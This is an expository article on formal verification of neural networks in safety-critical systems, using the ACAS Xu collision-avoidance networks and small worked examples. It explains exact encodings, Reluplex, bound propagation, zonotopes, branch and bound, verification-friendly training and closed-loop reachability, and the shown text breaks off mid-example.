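# Formal Verification of Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems: What It Proves, and the Limits of Specification, Scale and Translation

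## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have applied it for decades to computer chips, compilers and flight software. Since about 2010, researchers have been extending it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from code written line by line. Much of this work is on networks that steer aircraft, vehicles and other equipment where an error can kill people.

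### Networks as functions

Researchers most often verify feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. Each layer of such a network multiplies a list of numbers $x$ by a matrix of weights $A$, adds a list of constants $b$, and passes each result through a fixed non-linear function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number a layer outputs is the value of one neuron. Each layer feeds the next, so the whole network is a function $f$ from one list of numbers to another. Training adjusts the weights and constants. After training, $f$ is fixed, and one can ask mathematical questions about it.

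Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two tiny examples, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2),$$

which always equals the larger of the two inputs. The second has the same shape and messier weights, of the kind that training tends to produce:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 0.24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2) + 0.84\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2) + 0.97\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2) + 0.07.$$

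The function $g$ is harder to identify. Its value is 3.049 at $(3, 2)$ and 9.026 at $(4, 9)$, so it seems to approximate the maximum of its two inputs.

### Tests and proofs

Suppose someone wants to use $g$ as a maximum function for inputs between 0 and 1, and requires that the output never exceed the larger input by more than 0.1. A tester would run $g$ on some inputs and check each output against this limit. Nearly all such tests pass, but $g(1, 0)$ is 1.148, which exceeds the larger input by 0.148. The inputs that violate the requirement form a thin sliver along one edge of the square of possible inputs. The sliver covers about 1.6% of the square's area, so ten random tests would miss it about 85% of the time.

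With the margin relaxed to 0.15, the requirement holds everywhere on the square. No number of passing tests could establish this, because the square contains infinitely many points, but a short proof can. Each ReLU neuron is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero). For any fixed combination of active and inactive neurons, $g$ is a linear formula, so its worst overshoot must lie at a corner of the region where that formula applies. Only three combinations matter on this square, and their worst overshoots are 0.07, 0.07 and 0.148, all below 0.15.

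The general form of the claim is

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\ f(x) \in Y,$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs covered and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call the two conditions the precondition and the postcondition, terms they share with conventional software verification. A single requirement of this form is a property. A specification is the precise statement of everything the system must do, and it may contain many properties. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property or to find a counterexample, meaning an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. The point $(1, 0)$ is a counterexample to the 0.1 property. In practice, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, verifiers attack the problem from this second side: they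 search for a counterexample, and the property is proved if the search shows that none can exist.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound verifier that is not complete sometimes returns "unknown", usually because it has replaced the exact calculation with an overestimate that is faster to compute. For $g$, taking the largest value each neuron reaches anywhere on the square and adding up the contributions gives an upper limit of about 2.15 on the output. That limit is correct, but the true maximum is 1.148 because the neurons do not all reach their largest values at the same input. A verifier relying on the 2.15 limit could not prove that the output stays below 1.2, although it does. Incompleteness of this kind wastes effort, but unsoundness is much worse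 because it can lead to a faulty system being certified.

Urban and Miné (2021) note in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, so each tool for verifying ordinary programs gives up full automation, generality or completeness. Complete verifiers do exist for ReLU networks, because these networks have no loops and each neuron has only two cases. However, verifying them is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

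### How the field arose

Urban and Miné trace the idea of proving programs correct to a work by Alan Turing in the late 1940s. They credit the first systematic methods to Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur, who proved small programs correct with pen and paper in the late 1960s. Proofs of realistic programs are far too long to check by hand, so researchers spent the following decades building tools. Abstract interpretation, from the late 1970s, computes an overestimate of everything a program might do and checks that it contains nothing bad. Model checking, from the 1980s, explores every state of a finite model of the system. Aviation adopted such tools early. In the 2010s a revision of DO-178, the international standard for aircraft software, made certification by formal methods possible, and an analyser called Astrée can now check programs of a few million lines for run-time errors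 with very few false alarms. A regulator would measure a neural network against roughly this level of assurance.

The verification of neural networks drew wider attention after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that imperceptible changes to an image could flip the decision of an otherwise accurate network. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. High accuracy on test images had not revealed this vulnerability. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's classification from red to green.

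The discovery also supplied a property that people could write down, which is that small changes to an input should not change the network's answer. This property, local robustness, holds when the network gives every input within a small distance $\delta$ of a given input $x$ the same label as $x$. For most image tasks, nobody can write down a precise definition of the correct answer. Bollig observes that we have no such definition of when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, add that a network cannot learn local robustness from data alone, because the property concerns points that are not in the data.

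The first verifiers already existed by then, but they worked only on a very small scale. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella approximated a network's smooth activation functions with straight pieces and passed the result to a general-purpose logic solver, which let them verify networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. Some methods from 2016 went further by simplifying the question. One considered only neighbourhoods so small that no ReLU neuron switches between active and inactive, and another checked a finite set of points instead of the whole region. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, dropped these simplifications and handled networks with 300 ReLU neurons, using a method that avoids splitting many of the neurons into cases. Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared the tools on common problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification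 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 of them, and the benchmarks still include the networks that Katz and colleagues used in 2017.

### The running example: ACAS Xu

Those networks come from aviation. Large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision, and ACAS X is a newer design meant to improve on it. The variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, gives advice on horizontal turns. Its designers computed the advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raises concerns for certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained neural networks that reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. These networks are an early prototype, and they are well known among verification researchers mainly because their size is convenient.

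A network in this role is a learned controller that chooses the actions of a physical system, in this case the turns of an aircraft. The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated in altitude. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, for a total of 300. It receives five numbers about the two aircraft, the "ownship" that carries the system and the "intruder", and returns a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

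Developers had previously assessed the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because the inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between any two simulated cases. They stated ten properties instead. The third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict" will not be the lowest. In numbers, the set $X$ is as follows.

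| Input | Meaning | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance to the intruder, in feet | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| $\theta$ | direction of the intruder from the ownship's heading, in radians | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| $\psi$ | intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians | 3.10 or more |
| $v_{\text{own}}$ | speed of the ownship, in feet per second | 980 or more |
| $v_{\text{int}}$ | speed of the intruder, in feet per second | 960 or more |

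The requirement on the output is

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\ f_{\text{COC}}(x) > \min_i f_i(x),$$

where $f_{\text{COC}}$ is the score for "clear of conflict" and $i$ runs over the five advisories. Katz and colleagues posed this for 42 of the 45 networks and proved it for all of them.

The property's wording and its numerical bounds do not quite match. A relative heading of $\pi$, about 3.14, means that the aircraft fly in exactly opposite directions, so $\psi \ge 3.10$ allows a deviation of up to about 2.4 degrees to one side. But the angle runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so an intruder that deviates slightly to the other side has a heading near −3.12. That intruder is also "moving towards the ownship", but the proof does not cover it.

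### The network, the loop and the world

Property 3 is an open-loop property, which means it concerns one pass through the network and does not involve the aircraft that the network steers. A closed-loop property concerns the network and the aircraft running together over time, for instance that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

The difference is large, as a calculation for property 3 shows. Two aircraft flying at each other at the speeds in the table close at more than 1,900 feet per second. If they are at the same altitude and 1,800 feet apart, they will be within 500 feet of each other in under 0.7 seconds. In that time, even a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by only about 2 degrees, so the near-collision happens even if the network satisfies the property. The property is still worth checking, because a network that returned "clear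 of conflict" at that moment would be defective. But the aircraft's survival depends on whether the advisories of the preceding minute kept them out of the region $X$ altogether.

Proving a closed-loop property requires an environment model, a mathematical description of the system under control and its surroundings. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows a new advisory every second exactly and at once, and that the sensors are free of noise. They acknowledge that real intruders turn and real pilots hesitate, but argue that a safe system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. They found a failure under these assumptions, which is much more informative than a success would have been, because a proof of safety under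 ideal conditions would not show that the system is safe under ordinary ones.

Every proof of this kind is therefore about a model, and what it implies about the world depends on how well the model fits. This is true even of the network itself. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a verifier examines a translation $f^*$ of the trained network $f$ into ONNX, a standard file format, rather than $f$ itself. Many verifiers then reason about $f^*$ in exact real numbers, whereas the onboard computer rounds at every step. Rounding can make a counterexample very close to the boundary appear or vanish, so Ladner and colleagues had to address this discrepancy in the rules of their competition.

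### Where opinions divide

Neural network verification has three recurring limitations. The first is specification, because a proof is worth no more than the property it proves, and for many tasks, especially those that involve people and chance, nobody knows how to state the intended property precisely. The second is scale, because proofs become harder to find as the network grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes verification beyond a few million neurons as still a challenge. Proofs also become harder to find as the number of subsystems grows, since someone has to combine the proofs about each into a proof about the whole. The third is translation, because people must put the network, the property and the surroundings into a formal language before any proof can start, which takes labour and leaves room for mistakes.

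How much these limitations matter depends on what one wants to prove, and researchers disagree about that. Katz and colleagues represent the view that one should verify the trained network itself, because it is a definite mathematical function and questions about it can be settled conclusively. Others would verify the control loop, or leave the network unverified and add a simpler, verified guard that overrides dangerous actions. A more ambitious programme, associated with Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro and with David Dalrymple and colleagues, seeks guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* rejects that programme, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that no one has a symbolic model of the world good enough to extend the guarantees to physical behaviour. Still others treat a proof as one kind of evidence,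 to weigh together with tests, simulations and operating experience. Aviation already takes a somewhat similar approach to conventional software. In the practice that Urban and Miné describe, formal proofs replace some of the older tests and reviews and supplement the rest.

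## The case for proving properties of the trained network

Most people who build verifiers start from the network itself. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer did so at Stanford with the ACAS Xu networks. The groups of Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, Taylor Johnson at Vanderbilt and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook now develop some of the leading tools. They argue that a trained network is a fixed function, so people can prove things about it without understanding it. Bollig compares the network to a program because it follows precise instructions, even though a machine rather than a person produced it. A computer can therefore try to work out what the network does over a whole region of inputs.

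Proof is most useful where random tests rarely reach. The region in property 3 of ACAS Xu, which contains head-on encounters at close range, takes up about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space, so a tester drawing inputs uniformly at random would need about 40 million draws on average to hit it once. Testers can choose inputs from the region deliberately, but only a proof covers every point in it.

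Either result is also useful. A proof means engineers don't need to check the property again unless the weights change, and a counterexample shows them where the fault is.

In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), Kuper, Katz and colleagues set out a programme based on this view. They wanted to build solvers that exploit the structure of neural networks and to design networks that such solvers can handle.

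One tiny network is enough to show how the main methods work. It has a single input, two ReLU neurons and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The property to prove is $y \le 1.5$. A person can see that $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, so its maximum is 1 and the property holds with room to spare. A verifier has to get there without recognising the function. (Katz and colleagues use the same network as an illustration, although they describe its output as identical to its input, which is true only when $x$ is not negative.)

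### Exact encodings

A counterexample here would be an $x$ between −1 and 1 with $y > 1.5$. To search for one, a verifier can write the network out as a list of constraints, with $z$ for the number that enters a neuron and $a$ for the number that leaves it:

$$z_1 = x,\quad a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1),\quad z_2 = -x,\quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),\quad y = a_1 + a_2.$$

Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs, and fast methods for linear constraints have existed for decades. Each ReLU requires that either $z \ge 0$ and $a = z$, or $z \le 0$ and $a = 0$.

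A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) can handle such a mixture. It searches through the either-or choices and uses a separate procedure to solve the arithmetic that remains after each choice. The tiny network has four combinations of active and inactive neurons. If only the first neuron is active, then $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, then $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. If both are active or both inactive, $x$ and $y$ must be 0. No combination allows $y > 1.5$, so the property is true.

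$n$ neurons have $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive states. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so no solver can check them all one by one.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) expresses the same choice with a variable $d$ that must be either 0 or 1. If $M$ is a number at least as large as $z$ can ever get in either direction, the constraints

$$a \ge 0,\quad a \ge z,\quad a \le Md,\quad a \le z + M(1-d)$$

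force $a = z$ when $d = 1$ and $a = 0$ when $d = 0$. A typical MILP solver first lets $d$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem, and branches on $d$ only if that problem does not settle the matter.

How well this works depends heavily on $M$. In the example, every neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so $M = 1$ is allowed. With fractional $d$, the constraints then imply $a_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $a_2 \le (1-x)/2$. These limits add up to 1, which completes the proof without branching. With $M = 100$ the encoding is still correct, but the same step gives only $y \le 100$, so the solver has to branch. It therefore helps to compute tight limits on each neuron beforehand. The tool α,β-CROWN does this when it uses MILP on smaller networks, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues.

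### Reluplex

In 2017, general-purpose solvers performed poorly on networks of realistic size. Katz and colleagues tested several on eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Gurobi was quick on questions that didn't require splitting into cases, but ran out of time on the rest. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built for this kind of problem, answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

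Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted limits, and the method repairs those one at a time. Reluplex similarly lets the trial values of $z$ and $a$ violate the ReLU relation temporarily before repairing them. It splits on a neuron, considering the active and inactive cases separately, only after repairing that neuron five times.

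Katz and colleagues show this on the tiny network by asking whether any $x$ between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. All trial values start at 0, so $y$ is too small. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The equation $y = a_1 + a_2$ no longer balances, so Reluplex raises $a_1$ to 0.5.
3. Now the first neuron has output 0.5 but input 0. Reluplex raises $z_1$ to 0.5.
4. Since $z_1 = x$, it raises $x$ to 0.5 as well, and $z_2$ becomes −0.5.
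5. The second neuron has a negative input and output 0, which is consistent. Every constraint holds, and $x = 0.5$ is the answer.

The search never split on a neuron.

To prove that something is impossible, a solver also needs to tighten the limits on its variables as it works. Suppose that some $x$ gave $y > 1.5$. Since neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ can exceed 1, both would have to be more than 0.5. A neuron with a positive output is active, so its input equals its output. Both $x$ and $-x$ would then have to be more than 0.5, which is a contradiction, so the solver proves the property without splitting into cases.

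On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the neurons, tightening the limits fixed all the others as active or inactive. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If the solver is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth at once. The algorithm is still used as a starting point. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework based on it for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image.

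### Bounds from intervals and lines

Bound propagation takes a different route. It computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot leave, and then compares the limits on the output with the property. In the simplest version each limit is an interval. If a neuron receives $z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and each $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the largest possible value of $z$ is

$$b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j l_j,$$

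and swapping $u_j$ and $l_j$ gives the smallest. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

In the example, $x$ and $-x$ both lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but does not prove $y \le 1.5$, because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. A neuron whose input is always positive or always negative needs no approximation. For an unstable neuron, whose input ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the ReLU curve lies between two straight lines, in the form that Kwiatkowska and Zhang give:

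$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the upper lines for the two neurons of the example are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. Adding them gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1,$$

which proves the property. The $x$ terms cancel, and this cancellation is exactly what the intervals missed. The two lines are also the ones that MILP produced with $M = 1$.

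CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, does this for deep networks. It starts with the formula for the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative, until only the network's inputs remain. The output can never exceed the resulting linear formula. A linear formula over a box of inputs reaches its maximum at a corner, so a program can calculate the limit directly.

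The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line is a free choice, and it can greatly affect how tight the limit is. In the example, the lower lines give $y \ge (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x$. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, this proves only that $y \ge -1$. Any choice with $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$ proves $y \ge 0$, which is the true minimum. The refinement α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly nudging them in the direction that tightens the limit.

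### Zonotopes and star sets

Other tools track a whole set of values as it passes through the network. They aim to find the set of outputs the network can produce from the given inputs, or at least a slightly larger set that is easier to describe.

A zonotope is a set with a centre and a list of directions, in which every point is the centre plus some amount of each direction, with all amounts between −1 and 1. To describe the example, let $x = \varepsilon_1$. On this range $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ always lies between $x/2$ and $x/2 + 1/2$, so a zonotope can represent it as the middle of that band plus a new, independent error term:

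$$a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon_2, \qquad a_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon_3.$$

The $\varepsilon_1$ terms cancel in the sum, leaving $y = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\varepsilon_2 + \tfrac14\varepsilon_3$. This lies between 0 and 1, so the property holds. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, both use zonotopes.

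A star set is more flexible, because it allows any list of linear constraints on its amounts. This makes exact computation possible. When a set reaches a neuron that only some of its points activate, the tool cuts the set in two and follows both pieces. In the example, one piece has $x$ from 0 to 1 with $y = x$, and the other has $x$ from −1 to 0 with $y = -x$. Together they form the network's exact graph. From this, a verifier can return every counterexample instead of just one. For the false property $y \le 0.8$, it would return all $x$ above 0.8 or below −0.8. An engineer can learn much more about the fault from these ranges than from a single point.

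Computing the exact set of reachable outputs takes a lot of computation because the number of pieces in the set can double at every neuron. NNV, the tool from Johnson's group, therefore tries other methods first. According to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues, it runs a limited number of simulations to look for a counterexample, then computes a coarse overestimate of the reachable outputs, then a finer one. It computes the exact set only if these steps have neither proved nor disproved the property.

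### Branch and bound

Intervals failed on the example, but they work if we split the input range at $x = 0$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 1 and the second outputs 0, so $y \le 1$. The other half gives the same limit, so the property holds for the whole range. Branch and bound repeats this process, computing a limit for each case, closing every case whose limit satisfies the property, and splitting the rest.

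Linear relaxation usually needs splits too. The tiny network is too simple to show this, but the function $g$ from the previous section does. Suppose we want to prove that its output stays below 1.2 on the unit square. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.15, and linear relaxation lowers it to about 1.57, which is still too high. Splitting on the third neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2)$, gives two cases. Where the neuron is inactive, it contributes nothing, and the bound falls to 1.07. Where it is active, it equals $1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2$ exactly, and the bound is 1.148, the true maximum. Both bounds are below 1.2, so this one split is enough to prove the claim.

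After a split, the verifier should also use the condition that defines the case. In the tiny network, $x \ge 0$ in the case where the first neuron is active. If the verifier still lets $x$ range from −1 to 1, it cannot prove that the second neuron is inactive. β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with an adjustable weight $\beta \ge 0$. Since $x \ge 0$ in this case, $-x \le -x + \beta x$, and setting $\beta = 1$ gives $-x \le 0$, so the second neuron is inactive throughout the case.

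α,β-CROWN combines these pieces: lines with adjustable slopes, splits with adjustable weights, and graphics processors (GPUs) to work on many cases at once. The procedure is complete for ReLU networks when the arithmetic is exact. In the worst case it splits until every neuron is fixed, and what remains is a linear problem that a solver can settle exactly.

What to split depends on the network. Splitting the input ranges works well for networks with only five inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu. A network that processes images has thousands of inputs, so tools split on neurons instead. PyRAT splits input ranges for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

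### ACAS Xu in 2017 and in 2026

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test ten properties of 45 collision-avoidance networks. They tested some properties on most of the networks and others on only one. In the table, a property is "unfinished" for a network if the solver ran out of time, and the hours cover only the finished cases.

| Property | Requirement in brief | Networks tested | Result in 2017 | Total hours |
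|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 |
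| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
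| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

In total there were 130 proofs, 36 refutations and 5 unfinished cases, and the finished ones took about ten days of computing.

The refutations did not all reveal faults in the networks. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 instead revealed a mistaken expectation about the networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable.

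Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one network. At the first input, Reluplex found a nearby input with a different advisory at distance $\delta = 0.05$, and proved that none exists within 0.025. Testing values in between would locate the safe distance to any desired precision. Proofs took much longer for larger neighbourhoods. At the fifth input, a proof took 6 seconds for $\delta = 0.01$ and about four hours for $\delta = 0.1$. Checking robustness for all inputs at once requires comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons. The researchers managed this only for small networks.

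Nine years later, verifying the same networks is routine. Ladner and colleagues gave the tools 116 seconds for each of 186 cases, which covered properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled every case, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. Bak and Doug Wehbe created Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. The totals are not directly comparable with those of 2017, because Katz and colleagues tested properties 2 to 4 on fewer networks, but the settled cases include all five that Reluplex could not finish. Property 1 had taken Reluplex an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it succeeded, while PyRAT needed less than three seconds per network, not counting start-up.

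Better hardware explains only part of this. Most of the tools in 2026 ran on a GPU, but Bak's older tool nnenum used ordinary processors and still found all 139 proofs. Splitting helps a great deal. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139. The times somewhat overstate how fast the tools are in general, since developers have had years to tune them on these particular networks. Even so, at speeds like these engineers could recheck the whole set of properties after each round of training, which was hardly practical when it took ten days.

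### Training networks that are easier to verify

The other half of the programme is to change the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the network is on each training example. To make a network robust, developers use a loss that also accounts for inputs close to each example.

In adversarial training, the training program searches the neighbourhood for an input with a high loss and trains the network on it. The search usually takes steps in the direction that increases the loss and returns to the neighbourhood whenever a step leads out of it. Training this way removes many violations, but the search may miss some, and a network without violations can still be hard to verify.

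Interval-bound training aims to make the network's properties easier to prove. The training program passes the whole neighbourhood of a training input through the network as intervals, then computes the loss from the lowest score they allow for the right label and the highest scores they allow for the wrong ones. Since these bounds depend on the weights through simple arithmetic, the program can adjust the weights to tighten them. CORA's developers offer a variant that uses zonotopes instead of intervals.

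The tiny network shows how the two methods differ. Give it an adjustable weight $w$, so that

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-wx),$$

and start from $w = 1$. Adversarial training looks for the worst input, finds $y = 1$, and has nothing to correct. Interval-bound training works with the limit $2w = 2$, which exceeds 1.5, and so reduces $w$ until it reaches 0.75. Interval arithmetic can then prove $y \le 1.5$ in one pass. However, the network now computes $0.75|x|$ instead of $|x|$, even though the original function satisfied the property all along. Interval-bound training can thus make a network worse at its task merely to suit a crude method of proof.

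Many developers therefore mix the two losses,

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,L_{\text{adversarial}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{interval}},$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In one image-recognition network that Ladner and colleagues describe, the interval loss is only a small addition to adversarial training, with a weight of 0.01. Whatever the mixture, training reduces the loss on the training examples and proves nothing about other inputs, so a verifier still has to check the finished network.

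Some choices about the network's structure also make verification easier. In early experiments, Kuper and colleagues found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones. They also point out that the designers of ACAS Xu used 45 small networks instead of one large one because of hardware limits, and that this happened to make verification easier. Their advice to prefer ReLUs to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid is less important now than it was in 2018, because α,β-CROWN now computes bounds for sigmoids, trigonometric functions and the attention layers of transformers.

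### What a proof establishes

For each of the 42 networks, the proof of property 3 covers every combination of the five real-valued inputs within the stated ranges. It involves no sampling or probability and does not depend on the training data. It applies only to the network's exact weights, so any retraining requires a new proof.

The proof assumes that the verifier works correctly and that the aircraft's computer evaluates the same function. Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers, and its developers acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Urban and Miné hold that such assumptions should be stated openly for every verification tool. A counterexample requires much less trust because anyone can run the network on it. An unfinished run or an answer of "unknown" supports no conclusion.

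Property 3 also requires very little, since a network that always advised "strong left" would satisfy it. Properties 5 and 9 do specify which way to turn, but each covers one network and a narrow range of situations. Property 5, for example, applies only when the intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away. The proofs establish nothing about the network's behaviour outside the regions that the properties describe. Broader properties would cover more, but they tend to be harder to prove. Property 7 covers every distance, angle and speed in the networks' range, and Reluplex could not finish checking it.

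All ten properties are open-loop, so even together they do not rule out a collision. Other researchers had analysed a version of ACAS X that still used a lookup table, looking for regions from which no collision can occur. Katz and colleagues recognised the limitation of their own properties and proposed combining the two analyses to verify that an aircraft following the networks' advice avoids the intruder.

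## The case for proving the control loop or guarding it

Control theorists usually define safety over time. A car is safe if it never hits anything, however odd its controller's output may look at a given moment. On this view, the properties worth proving are closed-loop ones. Matthias Althoff's group in Munich develops tools, including CORA, that compute where a controlled system can go. Claire Tomlin's group at Berkeley computes the states from which a system can stay safe. Also at Berkeley, Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry have argued, under the name "verified AI", for specifying and verifying the behaviour of whole systems that contain learned parts.

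One practical argument for this view is that a requirement on the whole system is often easier to write down than a requirement on the network alone. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) considers a robot that moves among obstacles on a flat floor. A LiDAR scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions, and a ReLU network turns these distances into a motion command. Nobody can say which command is right for every scan, but it is easy to state that the robot must never touch an obstacle.

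Sun and colleagues computed the starting positions from which the robot never hits an obstacle. They divided the floor into regions within which the processed scan is a linear function of the robot's position. They treated these regions as the states of a finite model and assumed at first that the robot could move from any region to any other. A solver then removed each move it could prove impossible, given the network's weights and the robot's dynamics. They marked the regions that touch an obstacle as unsafe, then every region from which the robot might enter an unsafe one, and repeated the second step until it marked no new regions. The unmarked regions are safe for all time. The finite model includes every move the real robot can make and perhaps some it can't, so the method may reject a safe starting position but never accepts an unsafe one. This guarantee holds only if the robot's motion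 is linear, the map of obstacles is right, the scanner keeps a fixed heading and its readings are exact.

### Following the loop through time

Most tools work forwards instead. Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get into from given starting states. At each step the network reads the state $x_t$ and outputs an action $u_t = N(x_t)$, and the environment model gives the next state, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t)$. Beginning with a set of starting states $X_0$, the tool repeats three operations:

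1. It encloses all outputs that the network can produce on $X_t$ in a set $U_t$, using methods such as zonotopes or bound propagation.
2. It encloses all states that can follow from $X_t$ under those actions in a set $X_{t+1}$.
3. It checks that $X_{t+1}$ contains no forbidden state.

If the check succeeds $k$ times, no run that starts in $X_0$ is in a forbidden state at any of the first $k$ steps.

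The difficulty is that overestimates feed on each other. Suppose that the state is a single number, that $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, and that the network is

$$N(x) = -\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

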